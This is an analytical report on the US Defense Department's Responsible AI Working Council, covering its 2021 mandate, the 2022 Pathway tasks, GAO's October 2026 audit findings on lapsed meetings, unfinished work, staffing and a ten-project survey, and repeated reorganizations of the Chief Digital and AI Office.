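# Assessments and criticisms of the DoD Responsible AI Working Council

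## What the council was created to do and how to judge it

The Responsible AI Working Council is a group of officials from across the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the current administration calls the Department of War. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set it up in May 2021 to coordinate how DoD carries out its commitments on the ethical and trustworthy use of artificial intelligence (AI). "Responsible AI" is DoD's name for its general approach of designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with five ethical principles it adopted in 2020.

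The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the council in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. Officials told GAO that DoD had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. One of them, Maven, dates from 2017 and identifies objects in imagery and video so that analysts can look into unusual activity almost as it happens.

DoD justifies Responsible AI partly by arguing that trustworthy systems are adopted faster, because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust. If that is right, a Responsible AI program that stalls fails by DoD's own standards as well as those of its critics.

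### The principles and the 2021 memo

The Secretary of Defense adopted the AI Ethical Principles in February 2020. In short form they are:

- Responsible: DoD personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: DoD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology and how it works in operation, and can audit its methods, data sources and design documents.
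- Reliable: each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- Governable: systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The principles cover all of DoD's AI, from business software to autonomous combat systems. Some are easier to test than others. A tester can check whether an operator can switch a system off, but testing for "appropriate" judgment is much harder because someone must first decide what is appropriate. The principle on bias requires steps rather than a specific result.

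Hicks tried to turn the principles into work. The Department of Defense (2021) issued the memo that created the council on May 26, over Hicks's signature, and in it Hicks named six "foundational tenets". These are priority areas, not further principles:

1. Governance: oversight and accountability, both in each part of DoD and across the whole.
2. Warfighter trust: training for the people who use AI, and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring and user feedback.
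3. Product and acquisition lifecycle: tools and policies for managing risk from the start of a project onward.
4. Requirements validation: Responsible AI as part of the formal requirements that a new capability has to meet.
5. Ecosystem: cooperation with other agencies, universities, industry and allies.
6. Workforce: recruiting, training and keeping people who know the subject.

The memo put the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then DoD's coordinator for Responsible AI, in charge. Its director was to coordinate the first round of work through the council. Hicks asked for members at the rank of colonel or Navy captain, or civilians of equivalent rank. They came from the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command, the General Counsel, the offices for privacy, data and information technology, the office that assesses program costs, and the director of operational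 testing. The under secretaries' offices for acquisition, budget, intelligence, policy, personnel and research also had seats, as did the Inspector General, DoD's internal watchdog.

The list is broad but has some gaps. Special Operations Command was the only combatant command on it, and the intelligence agencies had no seats of their own, though the JAIC could approve extra members. Members at the rank of colonel can share information and draft plans, but they can't commit a military service to spending money. Hicks also didn't give the council power to approve or stop an AI project.

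The JAIC had launched an earlier coordinating group, the Responsible AI Subcommittee, in March 2020. It had about 50 members from all the major components, meaning parts of DoD such as the services, defense agencies and combatant commands. The subcommittee met monthly, according to a JAIC blog post cited in Defense One's *DoD Outlines Tenets of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. Hicks set no meeting schedule for the new council, so the subcommittee's monthly meetings are a useful comparison.

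Hicks did set deadlines for the work. Counting from the date of the memo, they fell as follows.

| What was due | From whom | Deadline | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names of council members | Member organizations | 14 days | June 9, 2021 |
| Training for members | JAIC | 30 days after naming | July 9, 2021 at the latest |
| Initial strategy and implementation plan | Council | 90 days | August 24, 2021 |
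| Report on acquisition | Council | 120 days | September 23, 2021 |
| Presentation on workforce | Council | Fixed date | October 1, 2021 |
| Final strategy and implementation plan | Council | 150 days | October 23, 2021 |

The final plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, came out eight months late, after the council had taken almost 13 months to do a job that Hicks had given it five months to do. *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), released by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and dated June 22, announced that Hicks had signed the plan. By then DoD had absorbed the JAIC into the CDAO, and the upheaval probably caused some delay. But it is a poor excuse for missing the deadline, which passed in October 2021, before the December guidance that set up the CDAO's reporting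 line. Hicks did not ask anyone to publish the acquisition report or the workforce presentation, so outsiders have little evidence of whether the council met those two deadlines.

### The Pathway and the division of labor

In the memo, Hicks had called the council an "initial" working body and told it to propose its own future role. In the Pathway, which the Department of Defense (2022) issued in June, the council proposed becoming a permanent working group that reports to the CDAO's governing council. The governing council is a separate four-star body that oversees data, analytics and AI for the whole department. Each member organization would appoint a Responsible AI lead, who would report progress and obstacles to the working council. Issues the working council could not settle could go through the governing council to the Deputy Secretary.

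The council became permanent in 2022, and the Pathway called on it to add the new leads as members and to "formalize its role through a charter" that the CDAO would approve. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reported a 2026 GAO finding that the council still had no charter.

Most of the Pathway is a list of 64 tasks, called lines of effort, grouped under the six tenets. Governance has sixteen of them and requirements validation only four. Each names an office, or several, with responsibility for it. Some examples show how much they differ:

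- The CDAO is to "fully staff" its own Responsible AI office with experts in technology, policy, acquisition, workforce and governance.
- The Joint Staff is to draft a memorandum on how the process for setting military requirements must change to take in the Pathway's work on testing and acquisition.
- DoD's senior official for privacy, civil liberties and transparency is to publish best practices for AI that uses personal information, covering privacy and unintended bias.
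- The CDAO, with the acquisition and research offices, is to write standard contract language. It should provide for independent government testing, and for immediate remedies when DoD cannot use a vendor's AI in line with the principles.

The last of these could change what a company has to deliver. Other tasks require much less. Under one, the CDAO must "explore whether a review procedure is needed" to keep warfighting capabilities consistent with the principles, and it could complete that task by recommending against one. A count of completed tasks is therefore a better measure of paperwork than of whether systems became safer. It is also a weak measure of punctuality, because most of the tasks under the first four tenets have no deadline in their wording. One exception gave the components' leads six months to report significant barriers, such as missing infrastructure for auditing AI.

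CDAO officials described the arrangement to GAO as "federated". The CDAO provides central guidance, policy, tools and training, and its small Responsible AI Division is the team most directly involved. The components carry out their share of the lines of effort and have to find the money, people and expertise themselves. The officials also said that appointing Responsible AI leads was among the first tasks DoD completed.

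There is a good argument for leaving this work to the components. The Navy knows its own ships and software better than a central office does, and a single rulebook for 378 uses of AI would fit many of them badly. The weakness is resources. In the Pathway, the council promised that leads would get adequate authority and staff, but it left each component to provide them. Council members are peers, so none of them can order a component that does little to do more. The meetings therefore matter more than they might appear to, because they give one service a chance to learn that another has already solved its problem, and give members a chance to notice that a task has stalled.

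DoD has also changed what it means by Responsible AI. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued a strategy that put speed first and called for an "AI first" fighting force. According to GAO, the strategy takes Responsible AI to mean using models free from usage policies, such as a developer's terms of service, that might limit lawful military applications. The 2021 tenets contain nothing similar. However, as of January 2026 GAO still treated the Pathway's assignment of duties as current DoD guidance. The Pathway also remains the fairest standard for judging the council, because the council was told to write it and then help carry it out.

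### What the auditors can do

Much of the evidence about the program comes from GAO and the Inspector General. Both make recommendations, which the Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026) defines as formal suggestions that follow careful study, but neither can compel an agency to act. An agency usually sees a report before publication and replies that it agrees or disagrees, and the auditors publish the reply.

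The law also requires the head of an agency to send Congress a written statement of what the agency has done or plans to do about GAO's recommendations. FindLaw's *31 U.S.C. § 720* gives the deadline as 180 days from the date of the report, which is April 12, 2027 for the October 2026 audit. The Inspector General must list significant unfinished recommendations in a report to Congress every six months. Any real pressure to act comes from Congress, which can hold hearings or write a recommendation into law.

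A recommendation stays open until the auditors are satisfied or stop pursuing it, and their labels can mislead. In the DoD Office of Inspector General's *What are recommendations?*, "resolved" means the agency has agreed to act but has not finished, while "closed" means it has done enough and supplied the documents to show it. GAO's *Recommendations* uses "closed" more loosely, for recommendations marked either implemented or not implemented.

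DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024) shows how the office follows up on its recommendations, though it covers DoD's wider AI governance, not the council. It recommended finishing an overdue plan for carrying out DoD's 2023 AI strategy and issuing two overdue policy documents. The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with either recommendation, but it provided the finished plan, so the evaluators closed the first. It said only that work on the policy documents was in progress, and the evaluators marked the second recommendation resolved but open until they could see the published texts.

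DoD is slower than most agencies to close GAO recommendations. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July letter from the head of GAO to the Secretary of Defense, reports that DoD had carried out 67 percent of the recommendations GAO made to it five years earlier, compared with 77 percent for the government as a whole. DoD had 1,567 recommendations still open. DoD's agreement with an auditor's recommendation is therefore some evidence that it will make the change, but far from proof.

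### Five tests

The commitments made from 2020 to 2022 are specific enough to provide five tests. The tests do not all apply to the same body, and a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on another.

1. Does the council meet, with defined duties? This is the test of the council itself. The Pathway called for a permanent group with a charter, so occasional meetings without one would be a partial pass at best.

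2. Is the planned work finished? The 64 lines of effort give a count, and 29 were incomplete as of April 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. The result reflects on the offices that own the tasks at least as much as on the council, which could only coordinate them.

3. Do AI projects apply the tenets? Here the evidence has to come from the projects. Did testers check a system within its defined uses? Does the contract allow independent testing? Do operators know how to report a fault? This is the test that matters most to anyone on the receiving end of the technology, and the hardest to run from outside.

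4. Is authority over the program defined and stable? Hicks promised "disciplined governance", and that needs an office that can settle disputes and lasts long enough to follow through. DoD has merged or moved the responsible office more than once since 2021. This is a test of the department's leadership, since the council had no say over where its parent office sat.

5. Do the commitments bind, and can outsiders check them? On its public website, in CDAO's *Responsible AI*, the office states that DoD does not develop or deploy AI unless it is aligned with the principles. That is an absolute promise. Yet the CDAO describes its main tool for keeping it, the Responsible AI Toolkit, as a "voluntary process", in words that the DoD Office of Inspector General quoted. The traceability principle, for its part, promises understanding to "relevant personnel" and offers nothing to the public, although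 Hicks gave the confidence of the American people as one of the reasons for the whole effort.

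## What the October 2026 audit found

GAO's audit provides the best evidence on three of the five tests: whether the council meets, whether DoD has finished the planned work, and whether AI projects apply the tenets. The evidence on meetings is simple and strong, but the findings about AI projects come from a survey of ten projects and require much more careful interpretation.

A 2024 Senate report accompanying the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2025 included a provision for GAO to review how DoD was carrying out and overseeing its Responsible AI guidance. According to Bot Mutiny, the resulting audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026 and produced a 24-page question-and-answer report for congressional committees.

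The auditors used DoD's guidance, the CDAO's records of progress on the Pathway, statements from officials, and the survey. Their findings therefore depend heavily on what officials chose to tell them. There is little reason to doubt CDAO officials' admission that their own council stopped meeting, but their accounts of what an office plans to do warrant more caution.

### The months without meetings

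The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a gap of between seven and eleven months. The JAIC's earlier subcommittee met monthly. On that schedule, the council would have missed at least seven meetings.

CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) mentions another, a government-wide effort on managing AI risks. This was probably the White House working group that DoD (2024) described. DoD co-chaired the group, which was adapting DoD's Responsible AI Toolkit so other federal agencies could use it to meet new minimum standards.

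CDAO staff were still producing Responsible AI guidance. A small office could reasonably put that work ahead of council meetings for a month or two, but doing so for most of a year is harder to defend. The components were going to use the generative AI toolkit, and the council was the obvious place to ask them what they needed from it. A monthly meeting of people already in these jobs would also have taken few resources. The council sat idle even while DoD was helping the rest of the government manage AI risks.

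The council stopped meeting within a few months of GAO starting its audit and resumed while the audit was still under way. The auditors' questions may have prompted the restart, but that is a guess. DoD also moved the CDAO under a different boss in August 2025, which is another possible trigger.

Officials from four components told GAO that they ran into Responsible AI problems during the gap and that collaboration would have helped. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their work under the Pathway. Air Force officials were building their own system for governing AI and struggled to find out what other components did, a problem the council existed to help with.

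This is evidence that work was slower and more isolated, but it doesn't establish that any AI system became less safe. The officials were also speaking with hindsight about help they might have received. Still, the lapse can't be defended on the grounds that nobody missed the meetings.

The CDAO has other ways to spread good practice. Its Capabilities and Development Branch plans to gather lessons from the use of Responsible AI tools and share them across DoD, officials told GAO. Its Policy Branch uses "sandboxes", joint exercises with other agencies that check real uses of AI against existing policy to find gaps and safety problems. If these work well, the council will matter somewhat less, but they mostly collect information centrally, and a service with a problem still needs somewhere to raise it with its peers.

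The council has resumed meeting, but GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again" because it has no charter setting out its roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule. The main benefit of a charter would be to make a lapse visible. The council had no required meeting dates in early 2025, but if a charter required quarterly meetings, a member could point to a missed one and complain to the CDAO's leadership. A charter would not give the council any staff, and officials could still ignore it.

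The council does poorly when judged on whether it meets and has defined duties. It has resumed meeting after a gap of most of a year, but its duties remain undefined more than four years after the Pathway called for a charter. This is the only audit finding that reflects directly on the council and on the CDAO as its convener; the others concern the wider program.

### Unfinished tasks and empty posts

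CDAO records from April 2026 listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort (45 percent) as incomplete. DoD had finished the other 35 in just under four years.

DoD had planned to be much further along. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared the count with percentage targets from the department's Strategic Management Plan for fiscal year 2025. The table converts those targets into approximate numbers of tasks.

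| Point in time | Share complete | Tasks complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target for the end of fiscal year 2024 (September 2024) | 56% | 36 |
| Target for the end of fiscal year 2025 (September 2025) | 76% | 49 |
| Actual count, April 2026 | 55% | 35 |
| Target for the end of fiscal year 2026 (September 2026) | 84% | 54 |

A year and a half after fiscal year 2024 ended, DoD was still one task short of that year's target. It had taken 46 months to finish 35 tasks, and would have had to finish 19 more in about five months to reach the 2026 target on time. At its average pace up to April, DoD would finish the remaining 29 tasks around the middle of 2029. This projection is rough because the remaining tasks may be harder, and the January 2026 strategy may lead DoD to drop or rewrite some of them.

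The count gives every task equal weight, although the tasks are plainly unequal. Appointing Responsible AI leads counts as much as writing contract language that lets the government test a vendor's AI independently. The groupings distort the total further because some contain more tasks than others. Finishing all 16 governance tasks would add 25 percentage points, while finishing the four requirements validation tasks, which would put Responsible AI into the formal requirements for every new capability, would add about six. The count also doesn't distinguish an incomplete task that needs only a signature from one that nobody has started.

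GAO found a more basic gap, according to Bureaucracy Times. The CDAO tracked whether tasks were completed but had no metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself. Simple metrics might include the share of AI projects with a documented risk assessment, or the share of contracts that allow independent testing. Without such metrics, the CDAO could finish all 64 tasks and still be unable to tell Congress whether its AI systems had become more trustworthy.

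The council is only partly responsible for the shortfall, because it could not command the offices that own the tasks. For most of a year, however, it did not meet to identify stalled tasks. The Joint Staff's trouble coordinating its Pathway work suggests that this did some harm. Separate counts for the start and end of the period without meetings would help measure the effect, but GAO's published figure covers only April 2026.

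Staffing is a clearer failure, and the CDAO and the leaders above it are responsible. A 2023 DoD memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including an AI ethicist and specialists in systems engineering and program management. The office had filled only three of them by February 2026, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports. GAO did not say which seven were vacant, so it is unclear whether the division had an ethicist.

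The Responsible AI Division is so small that one hire would move its vacancy rate by ten points, but three people is still very few for the work. CDAO officials described the division's job as building trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and removing policy and regulatory barriers. The Pathway directed the CDAO to fully staff its Responsible AI office, and it is hard to see how that task could count as complete.

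Any federated program still needs a center for some jobs, such as maintaining shared tools, tracking the Pathway and calling the council together. The center can arguably be small because the components do most of the work. That is a fair reason for authorizing ten posts rather than a hundred, but it does not explain why only three were filled.

The council may have lapsed because the division was short of people, which would fit the officials' explanation that other work got in the way. But the staffing figure is from February 2026, more than a year after the meetings stopped, and the division may have had more people in 2024. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the office was restructuring.

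### The survey of ten projects

To find out what was happening in AI projects, GAO surveyed ten components about one project each: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Hicks's 2021 list of council members gave Cyber Command and the three agencies no seats of their own, so the survey also covered components that the original council had reached only indirectly.

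The projects varied widely. They included automatic target recognition, in which software picks out possible targets, such as vehicles or ships, from sensor data, and agentic AI, in which systems carry out a series of steps toward a goal with limited human direction. The tenets apply to both, but the practical work differs. Monitoring a target recognition system largely means checking whether it stays accurate as the terrain, weather and enemy camouflage change. With an agent, someone also has to follow what it did at each step and be able to stop it partway.

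The main results were as follows.

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
| --- | --- |
| Governance tenet | All ten had taken at least one step to apply it |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to establish them in guidance |
| Monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said it would be continuous, three did not know |
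| Operational risks | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements | Four said that none were aligned with the tenets |

The six components that had identified operational risks gave a better answer than the four that had identified none, because every military AI system has risks and an office can't manage those it hasn't looked for. The figure of nine for oversight bodies overstates how many existed, because it includes components that had only begun to set one up.

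The finding on requirements is the most serious, though it has innocent explanations. A project office might demand high accuracy and thorough testing without connecting those demands to the tenets, and its system could still be sound. Another office might have written its requirements before the tenets existed. But Hicks made Responsible AI in requirements one of the six priorities in 2021, and four years later four of ten respondents could not point to one requirement that fitted the tenets. Requirements also give testers something to test against, and a contractor has much less reason to provide a safeguard that nobody has asked for.

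The three respondents who did not know about monitoring after deployment may have been early in their projects, and perhaps nobody had decided yet. Not knowing is reasonable for a prototype but bad for a system about to enter service. Being early is a weaker explanation for the four respondents that had identified no operational risks, because an office can begin listing what might go wrong well before it has a working system.

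Two written responses are more useful than the totals because they describe specific obstacles. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps told GAO it could not get Responsible AI tools on classified systems. Much of the military's most consequential work is classified, so a toolkit that runs only on unclassified networks can't be used on some of the projects that need it most. An Air Force response said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Without that information, the traceability principle is very hard to meet.

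Neither service can easily fix its problem alone. The CDAO provides the tools, and one program office has little power over a large AI vendor. A standard DoD contract clause would apply to all vendors. Both problems are good examples of issues for the council to collect and pass upward.

GAO cautioned that its results from ten projects do not represent the department as a whole, so a result of four in ten does not show that 40 percent of DoD's AI projects ignore the tenets. Ten projects are under 3 percent of the 378 reported uses of AI, and EconoTimes notes that CDAO officials thought the true total was probably higher. GAO took one project per component instead of drawing them at random, so the Army counts for no more than the much smaller Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Even in a random sample, four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, at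 the 95 percent confidence level.

GAO collected the answers between June 12 and August 14, 2025, while the council was idle or had only just restarted. Components might have given better answers after a year of regular meetings, but the lapse can't explain everything, since they had known about the tenets since 2021. Without an earlier survey for comparison, the effect of the lapse can't be separated from other causes. The answers also predate the January 2026 strategy, which put more emphasis on speed. GAO's summaries of the individual projects are current through March 2026.

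Self-reporting probably biases the answers in DoD's favor, because people answering an auditor have some reason to describe their projects favorably and little reason to invent failings. The admissions that an office had not identified risks, or had no matching requirements, are therefore more believable than the assurances that monitoring will be continuous.

The CDAO says on its website that DoD does not develop or deploy AI unless it is aligned with the ethical principles. One clear exception, even in a small sample, would make that false. GAO's survey comes close to showing one, but it asked about the tenets, which are priorities for the program, and not about the principles. A project could satisfy all five principles without any requirement that mentions the tenets. Still, an office that has not identified its system's operational risks has little basis for saying that the system is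 reliable or governable. At the least, some DoD offices in mid-2025 had not done the work needed to support the CDAO's claim.

### What GAO recommended

GAO recommended to the Secretary of Defense that the CDAO issue a charter defining the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and that it address the workforce needs of the Responsible AI Division. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering DoD to act on older recommendations, still open in May 2026, about how its offices work together on AI and how it manages its AI workforce. That request does not cover the charter or the division's vacancies, so progress on those depends for now on DoD's willingness to act.

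DoD replied by email that it agreed with both recommendations. EconoTimes reported that as of October 24, ten days after publication, GAO listed both as open and had set no completion date. GAO will update their status once it confirms what DoD has done.

The charter should be easy to complete because it needs only a few pages of text and the CDAO's approval, with no new money or hiring. A long delay would be hard to explain except by a lack of interest. The workforce recommendation is harder to carry out but less specific, since GAO asked the CDAO to address the division's needs without requiring it to fill seven posts. DoD agreed even though CDAO officials had told the auditors that they did not expect to fill the vacancies during the restructuring. Unless that changes, DoD will have to meet the recommendation some other way, for example by borrowing staff from the components or by deciding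 that the division needs fewer people than it thought in 2023.

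## Who was in charge: earlier audits and reorganizations

The restructuring that delayed hiring for the Responsible AI posts was the latest of several since 2018 in which DoD changed either the office that leads its AI work or the official that office reports to. Between 2022 and 2024, GAO and the Inspector General found that DoD had not clearly documented who was responsible for what. They were reviewing DoD's management of AI in general, not the council, but the council had no authority of its own and depended on the office that convened it.

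| Date | Event | Lead office reports to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2018 | DoD creates the JAIC | Chief Information Officer |
| February 2022 | The CDAO replaces the JAIC and three other offices | Deputy Secretary |
| November 2024 | Hicks approves the CDAO's founding directive | Secretary, on paper |
| August 2025 | DoD moves the CDAO down a level | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
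| November 2026 | DoD renames the CDAO | No change announced |

### Four offices become one

In December 2021, Hicks ordered the merger of the JAIC with the Defense Digital Service, the Office of Advancing Analytics and the Chief Data Officer. It took effect on February 1, 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), Hicks later said that the merged office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary so that it would be "empowered". Responsible AI stood to gain, since the council's parent office now reported to the official who had created the council.

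The merger was untidy from the start. A law required the Chief Data Officer to report through the Chief Information Officer, so Hicks could only align that post with the CDAO and ask for a draft bill to change the law. In the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), Hicks also told the CDAO to review, by May 1, who held which authorities. A founding directive formally setting out the office's duties and powers was to be ready for approval by June 1, 2022. Until then the CDAO would work from Hicks's memos, one of which covered how its role differed from those of other senior officials.

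### What GAO asked for in 2022

Eight weeks after the merger, GAO published an audit of DoD's AI strategies, its inventory of AI projects, and how its organizations worked together. Most of the evidence dated from the JAIC's time. GAO compared nine strategies and plans with a list of what a comprehensive strategy should contain. As a group, the documents covered goals and values fairly well, but GAO found that they only partly covered, or left out, risk, resources, and organizational roles and coordination.

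GAO also surveyed 39 DoD organizations and found no consistent definition of AI among them. The JAIC's 2021 inventory left out classified work. It listed 685 budget accounts with AI-related activities, a count that can't be compared with the 378 uses of AI that DoD reported in 2026. Without a consistent definition or a complete inventory, an office will struggle to check whether DoD is using AI responsibly.

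DoD agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since closed six as implemented, mainly because DoD had produced documents. For example, GAO closed the recommendation on performance indicators after the CDAO issued guidance describing a process for developing them, and the one on a common definition of terms after the CDAO issued a lexicon in September 2023. Yet when GAO followed up its later audit of the AI workforce, it found that DoD's plans still used inconsistent terms for AI staff.

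GAO's seventh recommendation, which bears most directly on who was in charge, was that DoD finish guidance defining the roles of the military services and other organizations that collaborate on AI. In September 2024, officials said the CDAO's founding directive would come out by October and a second document, the "Capstone Directive", would then define the components' roles. The founding directive came out in November 2024. In August 2026, the Capstone Directive was still not out, and officials told GAO they expected to finish it in April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation.

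The council's missing charter is the same kind of defect on a smaller scale. In both cases, DoD asked its components to work together without settling who had to do what. DoD knew about the problem, because the council wrote its call for a charter into the Pathway less than three months after GAO had warned about undefined roles. The Capstone Directive's delay is easier to excuse than the missing charter, because many organizations have to agree on the directive.

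### Buying AI and counting the people who work on it

In June 2023, GAO reported that DoD had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. DoD intended to write some but had no concrete plans or timeline. GAO had asked 13 companies how they bought AI, and their advice included settling data rights when negotiating a contract and testing proposed solutions. Both matter for Responsible AI because a program office that fails to secure access to a vendor's data or test results at the contract stage may later be unable to trace how the system works, as the Air Force told GAO in 2025.

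GAO made four recommendations. DoD agreed to all of them, but none is closed. GAO counts the first, on department-wide guidance, as partially addressed. By May 2025 the CDAO had drafted an appendix to its 2023 strategy to help with buying decisions, and the draft was in internal review. In the other three, GAO asks the Army, Navy and Air Force to issue their own guidance once the department-wide version exists, so all three services have been waiting for it. The Navy promised to update its guidance within 90 days of a new AI strategy from the CDAO, and some of its commands began drafting policy in the meantime. The Air Force was aiming for January 2026. The Army had given GAO no timeline as of March 2025.

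The weakness of this federated approach is that leaving the work to the components was supposed to let them move at their own speed, but each waited for the center to act, and the center was slow. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) added that DoD was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases because its policies did not require it. DoD agreed to change those policies.

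The December 2023 audit found that DoD could not identify its AI workforce. According to GAO, DoD normally identifies a workforce by writing a definition precise enough to decide who belongs, then coding the relevant jobs in its personnel databases. For AI, DoD had described the work roles and identified some occupations, such as computer scientist, whose members do AI work. It had not put anyone in charge of the remaining steps or set a timeline for them.

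Without the codes, DoD can't count its AI posts, so it can't work out how many are vacant, which skills are short or how many people it will need in five years. MeriTalk quotes one of the questions GAO said DoD could not answer: "Which positions require personnel with AI skills?" A budget request for more AI testers is hard to defend if nobody knows how many there are, and so is a training program if nobody can say how many people should take it.

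The gap also makes Responsible AI harder to plan, because a component that can't identify its AI staff can't easily tell whether it has enough people for its share of the Pathway. The CDAO could tell GAO that it had filled three of ten Responsible AI posts only because a memo had authorized ten, and DoD has no comparable figure for its entire AI workforce.

GAO has not closed any of these three recommendations either. DoD at first partially agreed with all of them. In August 2024 it sent GAO a plan with target dates but warned that it would need more money. By September 2025 it had provided nothing further.

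| GAO audit | Recommendations | Closed | Open | DoD's target for the open ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2022: strategies, inventory and roles | 7 | 6 | 1 | April 2027 |
| June 2023: buying AI | 4 | 0 | 4, one partially addressed | No date for the department-wide guidance |
| December 2023: AI workforce | 3 | 0 | 3, one partially addressed | September 2026 for job codes, March 2027 for assigning responsibility |

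Eight of the 14 recommendations are still open. The CDAO could satisfy the six closed ones largely by issuing documents centrally, while most of the open ones require several parts of DoD to agree or to change what they do. DoD's main weakness well before the council stopped meeting was therefore in getting its components to act together.

### The founding directive arrives 29 months late

Hicks's June 1, 2022 deadline passed without a founding directive. The DoD Office of Inspector General examined the delay in an evaluation that ran from January 2023 to June 2024. The evaluators had also planned to examine how the CDAO bought and developed AI, but they found enough problems with strategy and policy to limit the evaluation to those. As of June 2024, the directive and the instruction for implementing it were still drafts.

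Officials said the directive was delayed more than two years because it needed comments from across DoD and the administrative office that publishes policy was short of staff. Both reasons are believable, but these conditions are ordinary in a large department and hardly explain such a long delay.

The evaluators found two signs of confusion. First, the CDAO and the Chief Information Officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" covered. Hicks's 2022 memo had made the CDAO responsible for creating it, but the Chief Information Officer already ran DoD's information systems, and both offices worried that their responsibilities overlapped. Second, more than 60 authoritative documents, including directives and strategic guidance, still named one of the four merged offices as their owner. The draft directive and instruction would have canceled or absorbed six of them.

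There was some progress. The Chief Information Officer transferred two data-sharing policies to the CDAO in March 2024, and the two offices began building a database to track AI spending.

The CDAO disputed parts of the evaluation in a September 2024 letter from its acting deputy for policy, John Turner. Turner mainly objected to the evaluators' statement that the CDAO might be unable to oversee DoD's 2023 AI strategy without an approved plan for carrying it out. He replied that the CDAO was already following written guidance, which needed no separate approval because DoD leaders had signed the strategy itself. The Inspector General answered that the objection was moot because the CDAO had since supplied the finished guidance.

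Turner also wanted to change the conclusion that DoD "may not be effectively implementing or achieving the full benefits of AI". Turner called this a "credible claim" but proposed blaming DoD's "organizationally siloed structure" for uneven use of AI across components. The Inspector General refused because the evaluators had not studied that explanation and had no evidence for it.

Turner had a point about the plan, because work on the strategy was clearly going on without a formally approved one. A working group with people from 44 DoD organizations met twice in the spring of 2024. Those meetings also show that the CDAO could bring many organizations together when it wanted to, though it let the Responsible AI council stop meeting later that year. The proposed change of wording was much less convincing, because the CDAO was created in large part to overcome silos. The Inspector General's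 conclusion is cautious for a good reason, since the evaluators documented confusion between offices but no AI project that failed because of it.

The DoD Office of Inspector General released its report on November 18, 2024. The founding directive took effect the same day, more than 29 months after Hicks's deadline.

The Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024) makes the CDAO the lead for policy on AI assurance, including "the application of DoD's AI Ethical Principles" and responsible AI practices. It drops the disputed word "infrastructure" from the CDAO's main duties and refers to "digital services", which it defines. It also allows the CDAO to issue DoD instructions that assign work to other offices and components, after formal coordination with them. This gives the CDAO far more authority than the JAIC's director had over the council's members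 under the 2021 memo.

Responsible AI is a small part of the directive, though, and the directive does not mention the Responsible AI Working Council. One of the CDAO's 41 listed functions is to chair the CDAO Council, the four-star governing council. The directive cancels five older documents but not Hicks's 2021 memo creating the Responsible AI Working Council, so that memo still puts the defunct JAIC in charge.

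Unclear authority is a fair explanation for some of the slow progress from 2022 to 2024. It does not explain why the council stopped meeting in late 2024, around the time the CDAO received written authority over Responsible AI policy.

### The move under research and engineering

The arrangement lasted just under nine months. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg placed the CDAO under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, effective immediately. The CDAO had formally reported to the Secretary, but in practice to the Deputy Secretary. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise* reports that Feinberg's memo gave Michael 60 days to write a new AI strategy and 120 days to recommend updates to the founding directive.

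The Secretary issued a new AI strategy in January 2026, about three months after Feinberg's deadline. The recommended updates were due in December 2025, but officials were still coordinating changes to the directive in August 2026. Those changes are now also estimated for April 2027.

The Congressional Research Service called moving the AI office under R&D "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the JAIC's first director, told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'*, 2025) that the move sent the force a clear message: "This isn't a priority." Michael Horowitz, a former DoD policy official, called it "pretty risky". DoD replied that the move would add no layers of review, and the CDAO (2025) said it would speed up the use of AI across the department. One former official thought the move could help if it meant AI was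 becoming a normal part of DoD's work, but worried that it would slow deployment.

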